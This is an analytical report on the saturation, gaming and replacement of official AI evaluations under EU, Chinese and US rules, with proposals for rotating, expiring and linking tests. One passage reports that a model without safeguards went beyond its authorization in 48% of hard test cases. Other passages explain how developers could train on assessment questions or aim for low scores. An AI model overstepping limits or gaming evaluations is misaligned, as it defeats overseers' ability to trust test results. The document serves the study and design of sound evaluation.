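Suppose, using invented figures, that officials think 10% of new models could help a novice break into a company's network. 95% of these dangerous models pass a hacking test, but so do 30% of the harmless ones. A model that fails has less than a 1% chance of being dangerous, while one that passes has a 26% chance. A few years later, every model passes. If officials still start from 10%, a pass now leaves their estimate at 10%.

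Hacking tests are already reaching this point. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, models beat the median forecast for 2025 by 20 percentage points, the largest forecasting error among the tests Epoch AI discusses. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra saturates ExploitBench, with a score of 100%. That score is a reason for concern, but it can't show whether the next model is more dangerous than this one.

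Evaluators then need harder tests, experiments with people or expert judgment. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an early post by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. If they show a worrying increase in ability, staff spend another week or two probing the model by hand. The most serious cases go to outside experts and may involve studies of how much the model helps people, which can take several weeks.

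This arrangement saves effort only if some models do not trigger the second tier. Once every new model gets top scores on the automated tests, the tests no longer show which ones need closer attention. The institute would then have to examine every model by hand or write harder automated tests. The institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and thought the science was too immature for evaluations to certify a model as safe.

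If evaluators replace each saturated test with a harder one, they can raise the level of dangerous ability they tolerate without deciding to. A developer whose model has just passed a test of dangerous abilities would benefit from a harder test that the model fails, because the developer could then argue that the model is not dangerous. Sometimes this would be right, since the old test may have been too easy to indicate real danger. To avoid raising the tolerated level by accident, officials would have to define the danger separately from the test and show that the new test measures it more closely than the old one did.

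Officials may also disagree about whether a test is saturated. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test operator's standard software for connecting models to the puzzles. When the model was connected differently, it scored 99.9%, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). An agency that had qualified only the standard setup might believe the test still had a third of its range left. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the higher score would usually matter more, since people who want to misuse a model can choose their own software.

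### Saturated tests as minimum requirements

Advocates of qualification can object that a regulator often doesn't need to rank models. A driving test is useful even if nearly every candidate passes, because it keeps the others off the road. Similarly, Akhtar and colleagues argue that saturation is good news if the benchmark is valid and models reach the top because they have mastered the task. A test that no longer separates the leading models may also still identify weaker ones. In the third round of First Proof, the best system solved nine problems, while the one system built on an openly downloadable model made major errors in every answer.

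The objection is strongest for tests of behavior, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests or stays within its instructions. A perfect score is the goal of these tests, and the regulator needs to know whether each new model still achieves it. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorized to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra, the next major model, did so in none. The test had reached its limit, but it could still reveal that a later model had become worse.

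Reliability tests are also cheaper to extend than ability tests, because a regulator can make them more precise by running more attempts of the same kind, without hiring mathematicians to invent harder problems. If a model breaks a rule in none of 100 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. With no failures in 3,000 attempts, that limit falls to about 0.1%. But the attempts must be varied enough to represent real use, and a developer could still train the model for that kind of test. Refusal tests become less useful mainly when developers do this or when users find new ways to phrase harmful requests, and neither depends much on how fast models gain ability.

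A minimum requirement is less useful for dangerous abilities. Once every leading model can do what the test measures, the regulator knows those models have the ability, and repeating the test will not make them safer. The regulator then needs a different test to measure whether safeguards stop people from using the ability.

A test that every model passes may have stopped working. To find out, an agency could occasionally run its refusal test on a model that should fail, such as one without safety training. If that model passed too, the test would be worthless even as a minimum requirement.

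## What AI laws and standards fix today, and how they can be changed

How quickly officials can replace an obsolete or gameable test depends on which document names it and who can amend that document. AI rules in the European Union (EU), China and the United States are spread across statutes, guidance, technical standards and voluntary codes. Most require testing but don't name a specific test. However, the EU uses a fixed threshold of computing power to decide which models need the most testing, and a Chinese standard specifies how many questions to ask a model and what share of the answers must be acceptable.

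### The EU's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of July 27, 2026, presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Ten thousand chips each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach that threshold in about 29 days.

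The threshold is a proxy used to determine which developers must evaluate their models. It is not itself an evaluation, since nobody has to run the model to apply it, but it can become outdated, just as a benchmark can.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, explains why regulators chose computing power. A developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, it singles out the developers with the most money, and it can't leak into training data. But its link to ability has weakened. Models now gain ability by reasoning for longer when people use them, or by learning from data that other models generated, and it is often unclear how much of that computing belongs in the total. CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, also criticizes the Act for relying on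 one-dimensional thresholds.

The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and also lets it add benchmarks. *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from every member state, adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. If both agree early, the change can take effect sooner.

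So far the Commission has been slow to use this power. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the threshold was already seen as outdated. France and Germany wanted to raise it, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. An internal note from early 2026 still listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in late July 2026.

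By then, legislators had amended the Act itself. Parliament and the Council completed the full legislative procedure about eight months after the Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, while the Commission went a year without using a simpler procedure. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules. The delay therefore came from the Commission's choices, not the amendment procedure.

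People who agree that the threshold is outdated can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Suppose, with invented rates, that developers need half as much computing power each year to reach a given ability, while the leading developers use four times as much each year. After three years, the Commission would have to cut the threshold to an eighth of its original value to keep covering every model above a fixed level of danger, but multiply it by 64 to keep covering only the leaders' models. Erben and colleagues prefer the second aim and recommend a regularly reviewed threshold that covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Act's comparison with the most advanced models also suggests this aim.

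If the aim is to identify the leading models, the present threshold is too low and will cover more and more models. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to cross it in the coming months. This burdens both developers and the Commission. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began on August 2. Still, covering too many models is a milder failure than a safety test that dangerous models can pass. The threshold can also miss a capable model trained with unusually little computing power, but the Commission may designate such a model individually.

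A similar number in official guidance changed much faster. The Act does not say how much computing power makes a model "general-purpose", so the Commission addressed this in guidelines. The draft set the threshold at 10²² operations, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and the final guidelines of July 2025 set it at 10²³, as the technology news site The Stack reported. The Commission made this tenfold increase within months, without needing approval from Parliament or the Council. However, it was changing a draft, and officials may be less willing to revise a number once companies have planned around it.

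### Duties to test without a named test

Article 55, as reproduced by *AI Act Documents*, requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to conduct and document adversarial testing. A standardised protocol may not reflect the state of the art, which can move on while experts are agreeing on the protocol. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified 18 months after publishing it. A developer could follow a protocol exactly on a benchmark that is no longer very informative, and the Commission's AI Office would have to decide whether that was good enough.

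A code of practice from July 2025 adds some detail, and developers may sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, at least until a formal European standard covers the same duties. Its safety and security chapter lists types of evaluation method, such as question sets, adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people, but prescribes no particular benchmark or pass mark. The AI Office can encourage a revision of the code without going back to legislators. The Commission could also give a code general validity across the EU through a formal act, but LexisNexis lists codes of practice among the items the Commission had moved down its agenda for 2026.

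Conversations between officials and companies will determine much of what "state of the art" means in practice. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has supervised developers mainly through technical dialogue. It expects to continue doing so and to use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough. Officials can update their advice in these meetings as fast as the science changes. But if they tell one developer after another that a set of tests is acceptable, that set could become the expected one without a public decision that outsiders could challenge.

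The Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, are in the European Commission's *Article 15*. Providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of each and declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. The Commission must "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. This is weaker than the requirement Branford and Kraft describe, which is to benchmark all three. A provider has to measure accuracy but can choose the metric, so Branford and Kraft's worry about entrenched benchmarks would apply to Article 15 only if one metric became the accepted way to comply. Legal researchers are already trying to supply the missing detail. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) compares the article's legal terms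 with machine learning research to help people who will write the standards and benchmarks.

The Commission could still write a benchmark into the rules for general-purpose models under Article 51. The collection that includes the study by Erben and colleagues also has studies on identifying high-impact capabilities and on the role of safety benchmarks in assessing systemic risk. If the Commission adopted such a benchmark to classify models, a high score would bring extra duties, so some developers would want their models to do badly. The Commission could replace the benchmark through the same procedure it would use to change the threshold, and the replacement would take effect three to six months after adoption. That is short compared with the 22 months it took FrontierMath to go from very hard to nearly solved. But the Commission would first have to notice the problem and choose a new benchmark,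 and the Act sets no deadline for either.

### Harmonized standards

The detail for high-risk systems will come mainly from harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise. The company may use another method, but then it must itself show that the method meets the law. This resembles the qualification of drug tools and could create the same pressure to stay with the official method.

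Under the EU's general law on standards, from 2012, a member state or the European Parliament can object to the Commission that a harmonized standard does not fully meet the requirements it is meant to cover, and must explain why. After consulting a committee of national representatives and sometimes other experts, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's listing. If it withdraws the listing, the standard still exists, but companies that follow it are no longer presumed to meet those requirements. A researcher or company that finds a flaw has no right to start this procedure and would have to convince a government or Parliament to do so.

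A standard can also satisfy the law but be worse than a newer method. The objection procedure is for standards that don't satisfy the law, so a better method is not by itself a ground for withdrawing one. The standards bodies would have to revise the standard through their usual process. They normally review each standard at least once every five years and can do so sooner.

None of this has had much effect on AI yet. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to the law firm Steptoe. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect. The delay gives standards bodies more time to write the first version and companies less reason to settle on a method early.

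The amendments could also make the eventual standards more important. Steptoe explains that where a product law already lets a manufacturer assess itself against harmonized standards, adding a high-risk AI system does not by itself require an outside body to assess the product. Such a product might pass a weak test in a standard without any independent assessment. In other cases, the text from the Council of the EU lets the Commission limit particular requirements of the AI Act when a product law offers equivalent protection. Any tests would then come from that law and its own standards.

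### China's recipe for a safety test

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, is the closest existing thing to an officially specified AI evaluation. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and covers chatbots and other services that generate content for the public. It supports the official registration and testing of services that can influence public opinion. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, not compulsory, but a company that needs to register a service has an obvious reason to follow it.

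The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, gender discrimination, leaking trade secrets and, for services such as medical advice, serious scientific errors. Its main text requires that at least 90% of a model's sampled output contain none of these. The method for measuring that rate and most of the standard's other numbers are in an appendix marked "for reference".

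| What the standard specifies | Figure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output free of the listed risks | At least 90% | Main text |
| Questions in the bank for testing output | At least 2,000 | Appendix |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | Appendix |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | Appendix |
| Refusal rate on questions it should refuse | At least 95% | Appendix |
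| Refusal rate on questions it should answer | No more than 5% | Appendix |
| Updates to the question banks | At least once a month | Appendix |

To assess a model, staff draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the main bank and judge the answers by hand. They draw at least 1,000 for an automated check with keywords or classifiers, and the model has to reach 90% on both checks. They also test the model on at least 300 questions from each refusal bank. The model fails this part of the assessment if it misses any target.

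The samples are large enough to detect a clear shortfall. A model whose true rate of acceptable output was 88% would reach 90% on a random sample of 1,000 only about 3% of the time. The refusal test is less precise, since a model that truly refused 93% of the questions would still reach 95% on a sample of 300 about 10% of the time.

The two refusal targets are harder to game together than either would be alone. A developer could pass the first by training the model to refuse anything that touches on politics, but that model would fail the second, because the second question bank includes ordinary questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes.

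The standard describes how to build the question banks but does not publish any questions. It requires at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and whoever builds the bank chooses what the rest cover. Officials have fixed the categories and the pass marks but not the questions, which avoids the most obvious way for a test to become obsolete. Builders can add new slang or a new trick for getting around a model's safeguards within a month.

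The standard requires a monthly update but does not say how many questions have to change, so replacing ten of the 2,000 would meet the requirement. If the banks are the minimum size, a single assessment also draws half of the main questions and 60% of those in each refusal bank. A developer that saw the questions drawn would soon know most of the test.

Developers will often know the questions already, because the standard is addressed to service providers, who may build the question banks and run the assessment themselves. The standard also suggests that developers keep a bank of risky test questions, use it to optimize the model and then test the model again. Nothing in the passages on question banks identifies this as the assessment bank or requires developers to keep the two separate. Training a model on a broad set of dangerous requests is a sensible way to make it safer, but if the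 official assessment uses the same questions, the score will mainly show that the training worked on those questions.

The text shows that this kind of gaming is possible but not how often developers do it. To find out, somebody would have to retest the models with new questions. The standard is also a reference for government departments and outside evaluators, who could do the retesting.

Companies that must pass the test helped to write it, including DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. Universities and government bodies also took part. The companies' engineers know how models fail, but they also have an interest in targets that their own models can reach. Schuett and colleagues advise watching for industry dominance in standards bodies, though the list of drafters alone does not show who decided the pass marks.

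Chinese officials have already revised the document once. The committee behind the standard based it on TC260-003, technical guidance from February 2024. The national version followed 14 months later and came into force six months after that. The earlier text, translated into English by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had the question banks in its main body. The national version moved them to a reference appendix, which gave most of the numbers a weaker status, but it kept the 90% target in the main text.

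The benchmark that a center under China's industry ministry began to organize in July 2026 could be a more important change. It also covers 31 safety risks, possibly the same ones. A shared official question bank would stop developers from setting their own questions. It would also give every developer in the country the same target, so a leak would spoil the test for all of them.

### American laws that leave the choice to developers

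US states have gone furthest in fixing developers' duties while leaving the choice of tests open. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must explain in the framework how they assess catastrophic risks and take account of national and international standards, but they choose the evaluations themselves. They must review the framework at least once a year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, also rely mainly on developers' own frameworks.

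A developer in California can drop a saturated benchmark, or replace a demanding test with an easier one, by changing its framework and publishing the new version with its reasons. The public could see the change, but the law doesn't require any agency to approve it first.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition, but the legislature would have to pass an amendment to change it. The EU has a quicker way to change its threshold but no schedule for reviewing it.

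Illinois adds independent audits from 2028. Auditors will need something specific to check, but a developer's framework may describe its evaluations only in general terms. Auditors could respond by looking closely at whether the evaluations suit each model, or by developing a common checklist, which would be cheaper and easier to defend if something went wrong. With a checklist, a developer that used the listed tests would expect a smoother audit than one that used an unfamiliar method, even though legislators had not voted on the list.

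The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could supply such a list without intending to. In January 2026 it published draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models, covering how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. These practices are voluntary, as are its later drafts on building evaluations and on measuring how much AI helps people. They recommend methods and set no pass mark, so they are harder to train a model for than a fixed set of questions. NIST can also revise them without an act of Congress. But state laws that direct developers toward national standards give the practices more weight.

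The main federal test of frontier models in 2026 is the classified assessment of hacking ability that the president ordered in June. The president can amend the order at any time, and the agencies can presumably change the test without publishing anything. Secrecy makes it easier to replace test items that no longer work, but it would also keep outsiders from knowing if the agencies failed to replace them.

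### Who can change what

| Instrument | What it fixes | Who can change it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Normally three to six months after adoption, with no deadline for starting |
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | 10²³ operations | The Commission | No fixed period |
| EU code of practice | Kinds of evaluation | Drafters working with the AI Office | No fixed period |
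| EU harmonized standards | Technical methods, once finished | The standards bodies, while the Commission can withdraw the legal benefit | Routine review at least every five years |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Risk categories, pass marks and bank sizes | The standards authorities | 20 months from the earlier guidance to the standard's taking effect |
| China's question banks | Individual questions | Whoever maintains the bank | At least monthly |
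| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | A new law |
| Tests in a developer's own framework | Whatever the developer chooses | The developer | Can be immediate |
| NIST guidance | Recommended methods | NIST | No fixed period |

In the table, the evaluations that can change fastest are those the developer controls most directly. A company can replace its own evaluation at once, but it may pick one that makes its model look good. A legislature is harder for one company to sway, but it usually takes longer to make changes. China's standard keeps the pass marks under the authorities' control and lets the questions change monthly, but it leaves too much of the updating to the companies.

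A fast procedure for changing rules is not always used quickly. The Commission has a faster route to revision than California's legislature but had not used it by late July 2026, a year after the calls for revision became public. The European Pharmacopoeia's experts likewise had the power for years to remove the rabbit test from their standards before they did so.

### Observed and predicted lock-in

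The EU's computing threshold is the only one of these measures with some evidence of lock-in. Governments and experts called it outdated, and the Commission had the power to change it, but it stayed the same for at least another year. This evidence is incomplete because the critics had not agreed on a better number. The Commission also could not enforce the related duties until August 2026, so the delay did less harm than it would have if those duties were being enforced. The threshold's persistence shows that officials can neglect a number they are free to update, but not that they would keep a discredited safety test, because the threshold selects models for testing and is not itself a test.

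For the other instruments, lock-in is still a prediction. The code of practice dates from July 2025, and China's national standard took effect that November. The EU's high-risk duties and the Illinois audits have not begun. Some of these documents do not yet name a test that could become obsolete, and there has been little time to see whether a year-old standard is hard to revise.

The prediction is strongest where following an official document is a safe way to comply. Under a harmonized standard, a company that departs from the usual method has the burden of proof, as drug manufacturers did when they wanted to stop using the rabbit test. The prediction is weaker for the general duties in Article 55 and SB 53, which don't specify a particular benchmark. Developers under those duties could still settle on a standard set of tests out of habit, much as psychiatrists kept using the Hamilton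 scale. The law would then be only part of the reason, because AI companies already tend to report the same benchmarks as their competitors.

China's pass marks are likely to provide the first real evidence. If developers keep scoring above 95% on refusal tests while independent testers find more and more harmful answers, the authorities will have to decide whether to change the targets, the question banks or the rule on who writes them. Revising the standard quickly would weaken the critics' case against official tests. Knowingly leaving it unchanged for years would be a clear case of lock-in, and researchers could then ask how much of the delay came from the test's official status.

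## Ways to build replacement into an official evaluation

An official test can stay in force after it stops being useful because nobody has to check it. The FDA, for example, can modify or rescind a qualification, but no rule sets when it must review one. An agency that qualified an AI evaluation could decide in advance how the test will change, what will end its official status and who will prepare its replacement. No government is known to have qualified a frontier AI evaluation, so the evidence on such arrangements comes from banking, aviation, medical devices and unofficial benchmarks.

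### Secret and freshly drawn items

An agency can keep a large bank of test items secret, draw a random sample for each model and replace items that developers may have seen. This protects against memorization, since a model trained on 500 published prompts can't answer 500 new ones from memory. Akhtar and colleagues recommend rotating hidden subsets of items, although hidden items made no measurable difference to saturation in their small sample.

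Rotation makes scores harder to compare. If a model can answer 70% of the items in the bank, its scores on two random samples of 500 will typically differ by two or three percentage points by chance. A developer whose model scored just below the pass mark would gain from asking for another attempt, so the agency would have to limit retests or average the results.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI kept nearly all of FrontierMath's problems private, and 18 months passed before it reported fatal errors in about a third of them. A developer that fails a secret test can't easily appeal, because it can't point to a faulty question it has never seen.

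Esposito and Zhang answer this objection by having the agency hide its live questions but publish who governs it, what qualifies its evaluators, how it checks for contamination and whether the test is saturated. Their model assumes that publishing questions lowers a test's validity and that publishing procedures raises it by making the agency more accountable, so the model explains the proposal but doesn't test it. An independent panel could also examine disputed questions in confidence, and the agency could publish questions it no longer uses. Developers could then use those questions to practice for later ones in the same style.

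For its official stress test of large US banks, the Federal Reserve writes new scenarios each year, and it long kept some details of its models private. It estimates how each bank would fare in an invented recession and uses the result to set part of the capital the bank must hold. Banks and business groups filed a legal challenge in December 2024, according to a Senate Banking Committee document. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) invited comment on the models and proposed a regular disclosure process to make the test more transparent and accountable. The Federal Reserve (2026) completed the change on September 30, 2026. The vote was 6 to 1, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026), and the Fed will now seek comment on both models and scenarios every year.

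Michael Barr, a Fed governor, had opposed the plan. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate and would adjust their balance sheets temporarily to look safer. He noted that the Fed had acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but had not estimated by how much. He also pointed out that the Fed can't take back a model after publishing it. It is too early to know whether he was right about gaming. But the Fed gave up much of its secrecy within two years of the legal challenge, and AI developers might contest a secret test just as hard if failing it would hurt them enough.

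A secret test can still reward the wrong abilities. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, hiding the items and their weights narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three. One of those three was a clinical reasoning test meant mainly to measure knowledge. Its hidden version gave more credit for general reasoning, where the simulated developers were already strong, so scores rose without benefiting users. The simulation did not include a regulator that controls market access, so it offers little guidance on how developers would respond to a secret official test.

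### Expiry dates and requalification

An expiry date ends a test's official status unless somebody shows that the test still works. This puts the burden of proof on people who want to keep the test, whereas a permanent qualification puts it on people who want to remove it. Expiry dates mainly address neglect, but they can also help with any fault that a new review would reveal.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with aviation certification, proposes that each governance document state which events end its validity, how long it can go without a review even if none of those events occurs, and who has to start that review. The proposal is modeled on DO-330, an aviation standard for qualifying software tools, which lists the changes that require requalification. For an AI test, such an event might be a confirmed leak of the test or a new technique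 that draws much more ability out of the same AI model. The scheduled review would catch problems that nobody had noticed.

Expiry dates work only if renewal is quick. The FDA's targets for reviewing a change to a qualified tool add up to 16 months. If an AI agency worked at that pace and its qualifications lasted two years, a test's sponsor would have to apply for renewal eight months after approval, before much new evidence existed.

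A late or failed renewal could also leave no valid test. This does limited harm when the test is qualified but not legally required, because developers can go back to justifying their choice of test in each case. But if the law requires models to pass the test, officials must suspend the requirement, hold back new models or keep using the old test.

The Federal Reserve (2026) faced a similar choice while it was revising the stress test. In February 2026, it voted to keep banks' existing stress-related capital requirements until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that reflected public comments. Barr dissented in his *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026). He had warned that the comment process would make the tests stagnate, and he said the Fed was now freezing the requirements at outdated levels. The Fed had a reason to wait,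 but revising the test prolonged the use of old results.

An AI agency could allow one short extension of an expiring test and require developers to run a second test alongside it during that time. Officials with no replacement ready would still be tempted to renew a weak test, so the agency would have to fund the replacement well before the expiry date.

### Retirement triggers

A retirement trigger is a measurable condition that starts the removal of a test. If the test fails early, the trigger can start its removal sooner than an expiry date would. San Joaquin and colleagues list possible grounds for retirement but set no numerical limits, because they want the criteria to develop with experience, as case law does.

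Dean Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, does give numbers. He is an AI researcher, not the Fed governor, and he wrote the rules for an economic index that estimates how much companies could gain from AI. No regulator is known to have tried them. The index tracks the abilities of leading models with a basket of benchmarks, which changes as follows:

1. If the top five models average more than 90% on a benchmark, it leaves the basket in the next annual cycle.
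2. Its replacement must differ from the benchmarks already in the basket, have validation from an independent laboratory and correlate with performance on real tasks.
3. The index is calculated with both the old and new baskets for 90 days, and the two series are then joined, much as statisticians do when they change the goods in a consumer price index.

The 90% rule soon proved to have weaknesses. In February 2026, Dean Barr described SWE-bench Verified, at 80%, as approaching the limit, and named FrontierMath, at 40.3%, as one of two planned successors. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified that same month. Its faulty tests may have limited honest scores to about 84%, too low to reach the 90% trigger. By September, FrontierMath's top score had reached 94%, leaving little room for improvement on a benchmark named as a successor seven months earlier. Because reviews are annual, a benchmark that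 passes 90% just after one review can also stay in the basket for almost another year.

Akhtar and colleagues suggest revising or retiring a benchmark when the leading models become statistically indistinguishable. That rule could have flagged SWE-bench Verified when models reached its hidden ceiling. It could also retire a good test during a temporary pause in progress, so a plateau is a better reason for an audit than for automatic removal. OpenAI's decision is the best evidence for auditing at a plateau, because slow progress prompted the audit that found the faults, although no rule had required one. Such audits take a lot of work, because several engineers have to check each problem.

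Different tests need different triggers for replacement. Models are supposed to get near-perfect scores on a refusal test, so the agency should instead watch for leaks or for a gap between official scores and results on new kinds of request. On a test of dangerous abilities, developers who want low scores could keep the average under 90% by testing their models weakly, so the agency would have to rely on its own results.

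Sometimes only part of a test needs to be withdrawn. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a review of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The review found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined but only about 6.5% of questions overall. An agency could withdraw the virology section and keep the rest.

They also imagine an appeal over a test of whether models can help people make controlled chemicals. A government safety institute urgently retires the test and tells its developers afterward. The developers appeal and add the new compounds and data the institute asks for, and the institute then directs users to the improved version. In another scenario, the developers have run out of money, so the institute waits a set time for a reply and then retires the test itself.

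### Carrying a pass mark to a new test

Joining two series keeps an index continuous, but a regulator also needs to know which score on the new test represents the same standard as the old pass mark. It can find out by running both tests on the same models.

Suppose an AI system that checks prescriptions must catch at least 72% of the dangerous drug combinations in an official test, and the agency has written a harder test to replace the current one. All the scores here are invented.

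| When the agency compares the tests | Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | A | 52% | 21% |
| Early | B | 61% | 30% |
| Early | C | 68% | 38% |
| Early | D | 76% | 48% |
| Early | E | 85% | 61% |
| Two years later | F | 97% | 50% |
| Two years later | G | 98% | 74% |
| Two years later | H | 97% | 63% |
| Two years later | I | 98% | 58% |
| Two years later | J | 97% | 81% |

In the early comparison, the old pass mark of 72% lies halfway between the scores of C and D. Halfway between their scores on the new test is 43%, so that becomes the new mark:

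new mark = 38 + (72 − 68) ÷ (76 − 68) × (48 − 38) = 43

D and E still pass, while A, B and C still fail. If each test has 500 questions, every score has a standard error of about two points, so the agency would want more than two models close to the pass mark.

A simple ratio would be less reliable, because it can fit the average scores and still be wrong for models far from the average. The early models average 68.4% on the old test and 39.6% on the new one, so the agency could multiply old scores by 0.58. That would put the mark at about 42%, close to the better estimate, but it would predict 30% for A, which scored 21%.

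If the agency waits two years, the method fails. By then every model scores 97% or 98% on the old test, so none is near 72%, and one-point differences on the old test barely predict the much larger differences on the new one. A straight line fitted to these five models would put the new mark at about 31%. If H had scored 98% instead of 97% on the old test, the same calculation would give 78%.

The overlap therefore has to start while some models still score below the pass mark and others above it. A trigger set at an average score of 90% could easily be too late, since all five leading models might already be far above the mark. In the example, the early models averaged only 68%, so the agency would have needed to finish the new test before the old one seemed to need replacing.

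An agency that missed this window could still run the new test on models A to E if they remained available, which is the advantage San Joaquin and colleagues see in AI testing. The agency could require developers to keep some older models accessible for this purpose. Small current models that score near the old mark might also work, though their strengths could differ from those of the older models.

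Linking the tests also transfers the old test's faults to the new one. If leaked questions had added ten points to every early score on the old test, a model with an official score of 72% would have scored only 62% without the leak. The agency would then have set the new mark at about 31% and carried the effect of the leak into a clean test. To prevent this, it should compare the tests using fresh questions on both and check the new mark against evidence from real use.

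### Change plans agreed in advance

A change plan lets an agency approve future changes to a tool when it approves the tool itself. The FDA accepts such plans for medical devices that contain AI, so manufacturers can make planned improvements to their software without applying again each time. Congress wrote the arrangement into law in December 2022.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, with a newer version from August 2025) recommends a three-part plan in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer also sets the acceptance criteria in advance. If a change follows the authorized plan, the manufacturer can introduce it without another submission.

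The law also guards against gradual drift. When a company seeks clearance for a new device by claiming it is equivalent to an existing one, it must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorized, as it was before any changes made under the plan. An AI agency could likewise compare every revision of a test with the version it first qualified. Otherwise a series of small changes, each acceptable by itself, could add up to a much easier test.

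A plan for a chemistry benchmark might let the operator replace a quarter of the questions every six months, but only if the mix of topics stayed the same, outside chemists found errors in fewer than 2% of the new questions, and a fixed group of older models scored within two points of their previous results. Adding biology questions would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

Friends of Cancer Research has a narrower proposal for biomarkers, in which a sponsor would say in advance how it expects to extend the context of use and what clinical evidence each extension would need. This would make it easier to extend a good biomarker to new uses, but it wouldn't provide a way to replace a bad one.

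Change plans are the only design here that the FDA already uses for AI products. The agency's guidance includes no data on whether devices changed under a plan stayed safe and effective. A plan also covers only changes that somebody foresaw, so it suits routine updates better than the arrival of a new kind of AI system that makes the original tasks irrelevant.

Change plans reduce the number of full reviews, which partly addresses the serious objection that regulators lack the staff for frequent updates. Michael Barr doubted that the Fed's existing staff could publish scenarios and models, answer comments and then run the stress test every year. Friends of Cancer Research reports that the first two stages of the FDA's biomarker reviews often run about three and seven months over target, respectively. The group attributes this partly to competition from programs that companies fund through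 user fees, and suggests that qualification might need fees or other dedicated money too. Fees would give an AI agency a steadier budget but make it depend on the companies whose models it tests.

### Qualifying a method or an ability

An agency could also qualify a method of producing tests, or a defined ability to be measured, rather than particular questions. The qualification would specify the types of task, who may write and check them, and how testers should draw out a model's abilities and score its answers. A leaked or outdated question could then be replaced without changing the qualification.

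Friends of Cancer Research wants the FDA to let a biomarker keep its standing when laboratories adopt a better instrument. China's standard for chatbots allows some replacement, because it fixes the risk categories and pass marks but lets the question banks change monthly. It also lets developers build the banks that test their own models, a job that a qualified method would need to give to someone else.

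The main drawback is that scores are harder to compare, since two teams can follow the same instructions and write tests of very different difficulty. Before qualifying a method, the agency could have two teams each build a test and then run both tests on the same models. If a model scored 75% on one and 60% on the other, the method would be too loose to support a single pass mark.

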